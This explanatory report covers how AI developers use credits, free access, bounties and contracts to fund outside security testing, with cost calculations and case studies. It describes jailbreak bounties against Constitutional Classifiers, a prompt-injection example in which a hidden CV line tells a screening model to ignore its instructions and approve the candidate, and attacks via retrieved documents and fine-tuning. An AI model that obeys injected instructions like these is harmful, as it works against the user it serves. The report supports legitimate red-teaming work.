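# Model-access credits as incentives for external security testing of AI systems

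## What is a model-access credit, and why would a tester need one?

A model-access credit is a prepaid allowance for using an AI model, given by the model's developer. The developer states the allowance in dollars at list price, and the holder can spend it on the developer's services but cannot exchange it for cash. Developers give credits away for many reasons, most of them commercial. Some give them to outside security testers, hoping the testers will report weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

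External testers are people who do not work for an AI system's developer and who deliberately try to make the system fail in ways that could cause harm. This work is also known as red-teaming. The testers may be hobbyists, academics or professional security firms. All of them need a great deal of access to the model, and they normally have to pay for it because the leading models run on computers that the developers or their cloud partners control.

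### How developers sell model use

Developers measure the use of a model in tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Pricing* that a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Input tokens are everything the model reads to produce an answer, including attached files and the earlier part of the conversation. Output tokens are what it writes, and they cost more. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Testers who send many requests usually do so from a program, through an API (application programming interface), and pay these rates.

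Customers can pay for API use in advance. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* describes a balance that falls as the customer uses the API, with free credits used before purchased ones. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) and Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024) both distinguish purchased credits from those the company gives away. Under both sets of terms, a tester's credits have no cash value, cannot be sold or transferred, and expire after a year unless the company sets another date. OpenAI may also cancel the credits, or close the account, of anyone who tries to trade them.

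A tester could spend $1,000 in cash on rent or on access to a rival's model, but can spend a $1,000 credit only on the issuing developer's models. The credit is worth less than its face value to a tester who would never have bought that much use. The developer's cost of supplying it differs from both amounts.

A credit also differs from a discount, even when both save the tester the same amount. Anthropic mentions that academic and research discounts may be available. If a project uses $2,000 worth of tokens, the tester pays $1,000 with either a half-price discount or a $1,000 credit. But the discount requires payment from the first token, while the credit covers the first half of the work, so a student with no budget can begin only with the credit.

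Free test access is unbilled use of a particular model or safeguard, which the developer opens to a tester for the length of a programme. For example, participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* receive a free alias, a separate name under which their requests reach a copy of the newest model and its filters. They may use it only for authorised red-teaming. Because this access has no dollar balance, a tester who finishes early has nothing left to spend on other work, as a credit holder often would.

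### The model as target and the model as tool

Testers use models in two ways. Some tests target the model itself or the safeguards around it, while others use the model as a tool to find flaws in other software or infrastructure.

Anthropic's bounty is an example of a program in which the model is the target. Participants look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The company wants universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, so getting an answer to a single question does not qualify. Participants test their jailbreaks on a set of harmful biological questions that the company provides.

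Prompt injection is another attack that targets the model. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and these make the model act against the user's interests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The victim is the recruiter, who is the model's user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. David C argues that the weakness may never go away entirely, because a language model predicts the next token from all the text it is given, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. If that is right, testers will have to look for new injections each time a developer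 changes the model or connects it to something new.

When the model is used as a tool, a researcher might give it the source code of a program that opens image files. The model reads the code, suggests where a malformed image might crash the program, and writes test files to check. Any flaw this uncovers is in the image program, so the report goes to that program's maintainers, and the model's developer may have nothing to fix. Newer models are markedly better at this work. Anthropic reports results on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark named after the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos 5.2, which security teams must apply to use at full strength, scored 89.6%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

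The two uses give testers different amounts of choice over which model to use. Someone who wants to know whether Fable 5.2 resists jailbreaks has to pay Anthropic's price for that model, since a result on an older, cheaper one would not show whether Fable 5.2 does. Someone looking for bugs in an image program can choose among models and use the expensive one only on the parts of the code where cheaper ones fail.

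### Bounties, triage and safe harbor

The conventional way to reward outside testers is a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay cash for each accepted vulnerability report within a published scope. The scope lists the systems and kinds of flaw the organisation will pay for. HackerOne runs such schemes for other organisations, and its *AI Bug Bounty* recommends minimum payments for AI systems that already have some controls: $200 for a low-severity report, $750 for medium, $2,000 for high and $5,000 for critical. It suggests larger sums where earlier testers have found the easy flaws.

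Before any payment, staff triage each report by checking whether it is valid, whether it is new and how serious it is. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems, it assigned triage to two teams, one for safety and one for conventional security, which can pass reports to each other. A bounty's scope can be narrow. This one covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as browsing the web on the user's behalf, but it excludes jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns.

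Testers also need permission, because trying to get around safeguards can look exactly like the conduct for which a developer closes accounts or sues. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version for AI research in January 2026, on the ground that legal ambiguity can slow responsible testing. However, HackerOne defines safe harbor in terms of legal action and does not mention account bans. Testers who work on credits are more likely to face a ban than legal action, and they could lose their credits as a result. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to cancel a customer's credit balance when it suspends their use of its services.

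### Three ways to offer access as an incentive

A developer can grant access before the tester has found anything. The tester applies, describes the work and, if the developer agrees, receives an allowance to spend on it. The developer bears the cost of the tokens even if the tester never submits a report.

A developer can instead attach access to a bounty or a contracted test. Anthropic, for example, offers a free alias along with up to $35,000 in cash for a new universal jailbreak. The access removes the cost of trying, while a bounty pays for success and a contract fee pays for time. A tester who finds nothing in this kind of bounty isn't paid for the hours spent, but owes nothing for tokens.

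A developer can also issue credits as a reward after it accepts a report. Credits that depend on an action are already common in marketing. Anthropic, for example, gives subscribers promotional credit for completing a "Qualifying Action". In a security programme, that action would be submitting a report that the developer accepts. The tester would still need other means to pay for the search that produced the report, but could use the credits for another search with the same company's models.

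### What a test costs

How much any of this matters depends on the size of the bill, which follows from a short formula:

cost = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A run is one prompt and its answer, or one complete task by an agent. A tester searching for a universal jailbreak might try 100 candidate wordings on each of 20 questions, and run each combination five times because a model's answers vary. That makes 10,000 runs. At Fable 5.2's prices, a 1,000-token prompt costs $0.008 and a 500-token answer costs $0.02, so the whole search costs $280.

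Agents use far more tokens because the model rereads the history of the task at each step, including every file it has opened and every result it has received. If each step adds 5,000 tokens to that history, an agent will have read about a million tokens after 20 steps, though no more than 100,000 of them were new. A run on Fable 5.2 with a million tokens in and 50,000 out costs $8 plus $2, or $10, so a $1,000 credit buys 100 runs.

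The same two jobs cost very different amounts on different models. The table uses list prices from autumn 2026. Prices for the Claude models come from Anthropic, and those for OpenAI's two newest models come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026). The price for Daybreak Red, a model OpenAI reserves for approved security work, is OpenAI's listed rate.

| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | 10,000 prompts | One agent run | Runs for $1,000 |
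|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Red | $12.50 / $75 | $500 | $16.25 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $280 | $10 | 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $280 | $10 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $140 | $5 | 200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $70 | $2.50 | 400 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $35 | $1.25 | 800 |

Testers can reduce these costs. Anthropic charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate answer, which would bring the jailbreak search on Fable 5.2 down to $140. Caching saves even more on agent runs. The developer stores the part of the history that the model has already processed and charges much less to read it again ($0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2), although storing it costs a quarter more than ordinary input. If 900,000 of the agent's million input tokens come from the cache, the run costs about $3.20 instead of $10, and the $1,000 credit covers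 a little over 300 runs.

Repeated runs and longer tasks can quickly raise the cost further. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time, so a tester who has seen an attack succeed once must run it again, perhaps 20 times, to show that it is reliable. At $10 a run, confirming that single finding would cost $200. A 20-step task is also short compared with the work Anthropic describes, in which Fable 5.2 runs for days and coordinates hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. If each of a thousand subagents used as much as the run above, the total would be $10,000 without caching.

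Even the $280 search is a financial risk for a tester paying list price, given HackerOne's suggested minimum payments. The $200 for a low-severity report would not cover it. At $750, the tester would need to succeed in more than one search out of three just to recover the cost of the tokens, and would earn nothing for their time. Only the critical-severity payment leaves a comfortable margin, since about one success in 18 searches would recover the cost. A salaried researcher at a large firm may not notice such sums, but an independent tester or a student will, so access granted before the search begins makes the most difference to them.

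Safeguards can also limit what a tester can do with a model. Many questions about cybersecurity trigger the safeguards on Fable 5.2, and Anthropic then routes them to less capable models unless the security team has applied for adjusted treatment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said the stricter safeguards on its newest models may hinder some vulnerability research. A tester who uses the model as a tool may therefore need the developer's approval as well as credits. The same approval would make the test invalid for someone attacking the safeguards, who needs them to work as they do for the public.

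## How do programmes that grant credits before any finding work?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give credits to researchers who have not yet found anything. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supports studies of responsible deployment, AI's risks and its effects on society. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program supports work on AI safety and alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither programme is specifically for security, so testers applying to OpenAI's, for example, compete for credits with people who study fairness or the inner workings of models. OpenAI also has a Cybersecurity Grant Program, launched in 2023.

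The terms in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023).

| | OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers at academic or other research organisations; nonprofits that do research | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Adults with a defensive security project, alone or in a team |
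| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, rarely more | Steps of $10,000 at launch; no published amount for microgrants |
| Time to spend it | 12 months | No date given | No date given |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month | As proposals arrive |
| Duty to report flaws | None stated | None stated | None stated, but applicants must plan to share their results |
| Exemption from usage rules | None | None | None stated |

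Where a programme gives no date, the companies' general credit terms presumably apply, and the credits expire after a year.

The eligibility rules exclude some capable testers. A bug hunter with no institution cannot apply to OpenAI's research programme, even with a long record of reporting flaws elsewhere. OpenAI checks whether the proposal fits its research priorities and, to help prevent fraud, whether the applicant and institution are genuine. Anthropic does not list an affiliation among its conditions, but it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a single week. It does not reply to the people it turns down.

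### What a researcher can do with the credits

At the prices given above, $1,000 pays for about three and a half of the 10,000-prompt jailbreak searches on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Getting permission to run them is harder, because the credits do not exempt recipients from the developer's usage rules.

Anthropic warns applicants that it will act against any organisation whose prompts break its rules at too high a rate, even if the purpose is red-teaming. Because it also recommends that a research group share one account, one member's jailbreak attempts could cut off everyone else's access. A researcher who already collaborates closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. Anthropic directs other jailbreak researchers to its model safety bounty.

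OpenAI lists red-teaming among its research interests, under misuse, but holds credit recipients to the same policies as its other customers. Researchers who think OpenAI has suspended them by mistake can appeal through its help centre, but their work stops in the meantime, and the 12 months they have to use the credits keep running.

These rules suit some tests better than others. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured response times and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared cached prompts across users. Since a model answers a cached prompt faster, an attacker could use the timing to learn about other people's prompts. A study like this can use harmless text, so it is unlikely to trigger enforcement. A jailbreak search is more likely to do so because it consists largely of requests that the developer's rules forbid.

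Anthropic's credits also exclude fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own data) and unreleased models. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* dates the company's researcher access to 2022, before Claude was on sale, but Anthropic now reserves unreleased models for a very small number of testing partners. A credit holder therefore cannot start looking for flaws any earlier than an attacker with a paid account.

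University researchers may also need their employer's permission. In a case Lavinda describes in *After the Award* (2026), an AI company awarded a scientific team 25 seats on a shared workspace. The university required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Lavinda, who led the team, sent a request, received an automatic ticket and still had no decision 18 days later. This is one case, told by a participant, and it involved seats instead of credits, but a similar delay would use up part of the year that a credit holder has for the research.

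### OpenAI's cybersecurity grants

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million, which it planned to award as API credits, cash or an equivalent. The company wanted projects that use the model as a practical tool for defenders, for example to find security flaws in source code or patch them automatically.

Some grantees worked on the weaknesses of models themselves. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) describes a Berkeley laboratory that was developing defences against prompt injection, and a Dartmouth laboratory that was trying to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data. Both projects fit OpenAI's rule against funding offensive-security work. It is less clear how the rule applies to an MIT group on the same list, which was exploring automated red-teaming and testing AI agents on vulnerability-finding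 exercises. Still, a proposal simply to attack OpenAI's models would be a poor fit for the programme.

By March 2025, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects, or less than 3%. It then added microgrants of API credits for researchers who want to try out an idea quickly. Applicants for either award use the same form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, and say whether they want a full grant or only credits. The form allows up to 3,000 words for the proposal and requires a budget, a list of milestones and a plan for sharing the results.

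Applicants also have reason not to disclose an AI system's flaws in a proposal. Under the OpenAI grant terms, they should not send confidential or sensitive information, and the application form leaves the company free to develop similar ideas itself. A tester who already has a promising attack must therefore persuade the reviewers without explaining it fully.

In February 2026, OpenAI shifted its cybersecurity grant programme towards large-scale use of its models in cyber defence and committed $10 million in credits, according to a copy of the company's notice in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*.

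### From a proposal to a published flaw

Suppose a university researcher applies to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program in early January to test how well a model resists prompt injection. OpenAI reviews the proposal in March. If it approves, the credits usually arrive four to six weeks after the review ends, so in late April or May. The researcher then has a year to spend them and must apply again to get more. The programme description does not require researchers to report their findings to OpenAI, although OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before they apply.

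Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) used credits from OpenAI for research of this kind, reported in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*. They attacked two services that OpenAI offered with its GPT-4 model: fine-tuning, and an Assistants API that let the model retrieve information from documents and call functions in other software. Their attacks included prompt injection through retrieved documents and fine-tuning a model to divulge personal information. The acknowledgements thank OpenAI for the credits without naming a programme or an amount. The credits could not pay for the time of the three researchers who shared the main work equally, or of the team's technical writer and manager.

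Demonstrating a serious flaw can cost little in tokens. Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *No, of course I can!*, demonstrated a weakness in OpenAI's fine-tuning service with a training run that cost about $85. They first reported it to OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and received a bounty on 21 February. Those five weeks are about as long as a successful applicant to the research programme waits for credits after the review. Applying for credits first would have saved the team about $85 but taken longer than the whole disclosure process.

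Once researchers have found a flaw, they have to work out where to report it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes a report to Anthropic and xAI about AI agents that invent the names of online resources, which an attacker could then claim. Anthropic closed the report because its security bounty excludes this kind of model behaviour and the affected agents were other companies' products. It suggested another address for research on model behaviour, but the researchers wrote there and received no reply before they published. xAI also ruled the issue out of scope and referred the researchers to its safety team. The public descriptions of the credit programmes give recipients no address for reporting a flaw.

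Developers can respond better to a detailed report. In May 2026 a researcher named Green told several developers about a weakness in how their APIs handle reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. By Green's account, the developers did not acknowledge any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a later disclosure, in which a team supplied full technical details and early results showing that attackers could extract private data. The developers acknowledged this report, and the team's attacks then stopped working. Producing such evidence takes more model use than pointing out a suspected weakness, and credits can help pay for it.

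### Programmes at other developers

Google's nearest equivalent is the Gemini Academic Program. *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries to apply for API credits and higher rate limits. Google reviews applications monthly, does not state how much credit it grants and can withdraw the credits at its discretion. The programme's interests include safety evaluation, but its description does not mention red-teaming or security vulnerabilities.

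Lavinda's survey, which began with 15 access schemes for academics and nonprofits, lists no programme run by Microsoft, Meta, xAI or Mistral. This is only weak evidence that these companies offer nothing, because the survey also leaves out the Gemini Academic Program. Testers have less need of credits for some of these companies' models, because Meta and Mistral have released models that anyone can download. Kazdan and colleagues used several of them in their experiments. A tester still has to pay for the computers that run such a model, but does not need credits from its developer.

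### Google's cash grants

Google has been paying security researchers in advance for much longer, and in cash. In January 2015 it introduced Vulnerability Research Grants, which researchers receive before they start work and "with no strings attached" (Google, 2015).

Google's *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules* reserve the scheme for invited experts and for people who already report vulnerabilities to the company often and well. Grants for examining new products, or for finding ways to abuse Google's services, range from $500 to $3,133.70. The minimum is $1,337 for examining sensitive products or checking whether a recent fix works. Google may pay more for a particular proposal. Recipients can also claim the usual bounty for any vulnerability they find, and finding nothing does not reduce their chance of another grant.

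Google also asks recipients, including those who find nothing, to fill in an optional survey about what they examined. It says it benefits from knowing which products were hard to break. An ordinary bounty gives the company much less of this information, because a researcher without a finding has no report to submit. OpenAI and Anthropic include no such survey in the published terms of their research programmes. If a recipient spends $1,000 failing to break a model, the developer may not learn what the recipient tried unless it examines the usage logs or the researcher publishes the negative result.

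### How many flaws the grants have found

Some evidence suggests that Google's grants lead to discoveries. Early in 2015 the company gave one to Kamil Histamullin, a researcher in Russia, who soon found a problem in YouTube Creator Studio (Google, 2016). The best figures are for 2020, when Google awarded more than $400,000 to over 180 researchers, who sent back more than 200 reports that revealed more than 100 vulnerabilities (Google, 2021). That is roughly $2,200 per researcher and $4,000 per vulnerability. In the same year, Google paid $2.1 million in bounties for 300 bugs in its Chrome browser, or $7,000 each.

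The grants were probably a worse bargain than this comparison suggests. Google may have paid bounties for the same vulnerabilities on top of the grants, and experienced bug hunters would have found some of them anyway. The bugs may also have differed in severity. 2020 was also an unusual year, because Google made more than a third of the grants to help researchers continue their work during the Covid-19 crisis.

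Google's grant scheme later shrank. It gave over $200,000 to more than 120 researchers in 2021 (Google, 2022) and over $250,000 to more than 170 in 2022 (Google, 2023). The 2022 grants equalled about 2% of the $12 million Google paid in bounties that year, and Google did not say how many vulnerabilities researchers had found through the grants.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many vulnerability reports it received from credit recipients, in total or per grant. OpenAI's March 2025 update counted applications and funded projects and mentioned "critical insights" into areas such as prompt injection, but it did not count flaws. Lavinda found no stated measure of success for either company's research credits. The companies may not have the numbers, since recipients do not have to report what they find.

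The work of Pelrine and colleagues shows that credits can help researchers find flaws. It does not show how many grants it takes to find one flaw, or whether the team would have bought the tokens anyway. Google's 2020 results are a poor guide to either question because Google chose people with a record of finding vulnerabilities. The AI companies choose mainly by research topic, and many of their recipients are not looking for vulnerabilities.

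## How does free access work inside a bounty or a contracted test?

When a developer attaches free access to a bounty, it admits only people who have agreed to attack a particular system, whereas a research credit covers tokens whether or not the recipient looks for vulnerabilities. The developer pays bounty participants cash only if they succeed. In a contracted test, the developer picks the firm and agrees on the work in advance. In both arrangements, testers may get to use something that paying customers cannot buy, such as filters the developer has not yet released.

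### Anthropic's jailbreak bounty

Anthropic runs its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program through HackerOne and reviews applications as they arrive. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and open a Claude developer account with a HackerOne email address. Anthropic provides the free alias and the harmful biological questions. The terms do not limit how many tokens participants may use.

The target is a set of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds them. Staff list the kinds of content to allow and to block, for example allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. Claude then writes many examples of each kind, and Anthropic uses them to train one classifier that checks what the user sends and another that checks what the model writes. Anthropic's safety policy lets it release a model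 that could help people make weapons like mustard gas only if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so the company needs to know whether the filters work.

To earn the full reward, a participant must find a new jailbreak that works across the questions and produces detailed, accurate answers. Anthropic scores those answers against an internal rubric and pays on a sliding scale up to $35,000. It sets the amount at its own discretion, so participants cannot predict what a partial success would earn. Reports about ordinary flaws in Anthropic's websites and servers go to a separate programme.

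The top prize rose from $15,000 in Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty*, which opened in the summer of 2024, to $25,000 in its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Both rounds let participants attack safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released. The 2025 round was invitation-only so that Anthropic could answer submissions quickly, but it kept places for newcomers who could show experience of jailbreaking. The current programme mainly covers filters already in service, though Anthropic sometimes adds a round for filters it hopes to launch.

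Anthropic also gets attack data from participants whose attempts fail. The programme's terms let it indefinitely keep, use and publish everything participants submit to its products as part of the testing.

### What participants found

In the first test of the classifiers, Anthropic asked participants for a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. It estimates that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, an average of about 16 hours each. None succeeded. However, the classifiers in this test blocked too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power, so they might not have been practical in a real product.

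Anthropic then improved the filters and tested them with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% on a model without filters. The new version refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic than the unfiltered model and cost 23.7% more to run. A developer can cheaply repeat an automated test like this after every change, but the prompts are fixed in advance, whereas a person can study a refusal and try something else.

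Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a model in a February 2025 demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. In one week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, partly because the participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

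Claude graded the demo automatically by comparing each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail to count as harmful. The grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question, and most participants ran it again. Anthropic calculated that repeating the grading would have changed 0.26% of the results.

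Two features of the demo made jailbreaking easier than it would be in a real attack. The grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could investigate users who kept setting them off and update the filters. The successful jailbreak shows that the filters could fail under sustained attack, but it is weak evidence of how often they fail in normal use.

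Anthropic paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total. That is about $15 for each hour the participants collectively spent, but 335 of them received nothing. If finding a universal jailbreak always took 3,700 hours of collective effort, the current top prize of $35,000 would pay about $9.50 an hour on average. Skilled testers would presumably earn more than that, and beginners less.

The tokens were probably worth much less than the prizes. If each exchange had used 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the whole demo would have cost $8,400 at Fable 5.2's current prices, or about $25 per participant. Even exchanges five times as long would have cost less than the prizes. Free tokens are a small incentive for someone typing messages by hand, though testers who automate their attacks use far more of them.

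### OpenAI's biological-risk bounties

OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks that involve biological risks. In July 2025, its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions in a chat with no earlier messages. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts could win $10,000. A month later, the *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but required that the prompt not trigger OpenAI's checks for forbidden content.

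OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened on 23 April, reduced the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. Participants could test GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI invited biology red-teamers from a vetted list and considered other applicants. According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testing ran from 28 April to 27 July.

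Before that round ended, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prize, so the increase could mean that the prize had been too small for such a hard challenge, or that OpenAI now valued the result more. The permanent programme started with GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it would notify participants of later changes in scope, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the programme now covers the GPT-6 models.

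The table compares the main rounds at the two companies.

| Round | Who could take part | What they tested | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Invited testers | Unreleased filters | $15,000 |
| Anthropic demo, February 2025 | The public | Filters on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited testers, including new applicants | Unreleased filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
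| Anthropic, current | Accepted applicants | Free alias of the newest model and its filters | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, July and August 2025 | Vetted testers and accepted applicants | Ten-question challenge | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Vetted testers and accepted applicants | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, since July 2026 | Accepted applicants | GPT-5.6 at first, then later models | $50,000 |

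Anthropic offers testers both a prize and free access to the model, but OpenAI does not mention free access in its 2026 descriptions of the bounty. Applicants must already have a ChatGPT account, and those OpenAI accepts join a separate platform. Some participants may therefore be paying for a subscription while they test, in which case OpenAI is relying on the prize to attract them.

Both companies impose strict confidentiality. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need its permission to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, or to discuss the questions, the filters or the other participants.

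Companies have a good reason for this secrecy, since a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. But outsiders then cannot see how many reports a company rejects, or how long it takes to fix the flaws described in the reports it accepts. An academic whose career depends on publishing gives up more by agreeing to secrecy than a professional bug hunter does. By contrast, Pelrine and colleagues used research credits and could publish their attacks on OpenAI's services in full.

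### The Hacktron case

Testers can also use a model to attack an AI company's computer systems, and the model can come from a different company. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI.

The three researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, describe the operation in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026). They began with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. Members could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and they suspected this connection might lead further into OpenAI's systems.

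On 23 July the team examined how the forum handled uploaded images and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect one of the software libraries involved. It found that the installed version lacked some security fixes. By the early morning of 25 July, the team had control of the forum. A second flaw, in how OpenAI had set up its sign-in system, let them into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They used one employee's Codex to reach OpenAI's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything sensitive, they submitted a harmless proposal to change the code, then stopped. The operation took less than 72 hours.

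OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the team's first report and paid them $6,500 on 1 September. It said that its bounty explicitly excluded the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's own side. Hacktron took a legal risk by attacking the forum, but a tester who kept strictly to the published scope might never have found the route to the employees' accounts.

The case described in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) shows that a model can speed up a search through unfamiliar code. The researchers were professionals who had been researching AI companies for a few months, had looked for flaws in Discourse before, and chose the forum because they understood how OpenAI's services fitted together. Bradbury treats the case as a sign that AI is lowering the skill needed for sophisticated hacking, but a beginner with the same model would not have known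 what to target.

The $6,500 would buy about 1,300 of the Claude Opus 5.5 agent runs costed earlier, but as pay it comes to less than $2,200 for each of three people, for work that drew on months of preparation. OpenAI has since raised the top payment in its public security bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Credits from OpenAI would not have helped with the part of the work Claude did, and OpenAI's models might have refused to do it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (August 2026) reported that filters on OpenAI's commercially available models block most cybersecurity prompts. A developer that wants outsiders to test its infrastructure with its own models therefore has to relax its filters for them as well as pay for the tokens. Otherwise, testers will use whichever model will do the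 work.

### OpenAI's work with Hacktron and Cathedral

Two months after paying the bounty, OpenAI made Hacktron a partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 November. Hacktron is to examine whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services, the kind of connection it had exploited in July. Such an agreement lets a developer authorise one trusted firm to test things it does not want every bounty hunter to attack. But the developer can authorise attacks only on its own side of the connection, so the other company would have to permit tests of its servers.

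Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a separate security sprint (a short period of concentrated testing) with the firm Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work with OpenAI's staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences. Gavin Kliger, who runs Cathedral, said the work would also include testing fixes. Bounty hunters usually see little of that stage because their part largely ends when the company accepts their report.

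EconoTimes gives no financial terms for either arrangement. OpenAI may be paying the firms a fee, giving them free use of its models, or both. It probably doesn't bill Cathedral's researchers for using its models, since they work alongside its own staff, but this is only a guess. Whether access is free would matter a good deal to a small firm. At the listed price for Daybreak Red, OpenAI's restricted access tier for cybersecurity work, 10,000 of the agent runs costed earlier would come to $162,500.

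Hacktron may also have gained more from the partnership than from the bounty. A security firm can show other customers that OpenAI trusts it and might earn more from their business than from any single report. A student or hobbyist who finds an equally serious flaw has no firm for OpenAI to hire.

### Access that ordinary customers lack

Testers of unreleased safeguards can find a flaw before any attacker can use it. The developer can then repair the filter, delay the launch or decide that the risk is acceptable. If a customer finds the same flaw a week after launch, someone else with an account may already have found and used it.

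Government testers sometimes get even deeper access. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of a post by OpenAI, describes how the UK's AI Security Institute began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The two sides met about once a week, and the institute had access to testing resources that OpenAI does not make public and to specially configured versions of its systems. A version with one layer of protection switched off, for example, would let a tester check whether the next layer works on its own.

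A drawback of this depth is that some of the failures the institute found would be harder for an outside attacker to reproduce. They are still worth fixing, because an attacker might one day get past the outer layer, but counting them would exaggerate how exposed the public system is. A bounty that gives participants the same model and filters as the public measures that exposure more directly.

People who use a model as a tool need it to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and OpenAI recommends most defenders start there. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Approval for either level does not by itself make the tokens free, although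 OpenAI subsidises some defenders, as *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* explains.

Both kinds of tester also need to keep their accounts, which searching for jailbreaks can put at risk. Anthropic reduces this risk by giving bounty participants the separate alias. But its programme terms do not explicitly rule out banning participants, and they do not authorise the same attacks through a participant's ordinary access.

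OpenAI's position is less clear. In its 2026 biological rounds, it rewards only a prompt that gets past moderation unnoticed, yet most participants will trigger moderation many times before they find one, if they ever do. OpenAI does not say in its July announcement whether those failures count against the ChatGPT account that each applicant must already have. It could easily add a sentence ruling that out, which might attract testers who use the same account for their work.

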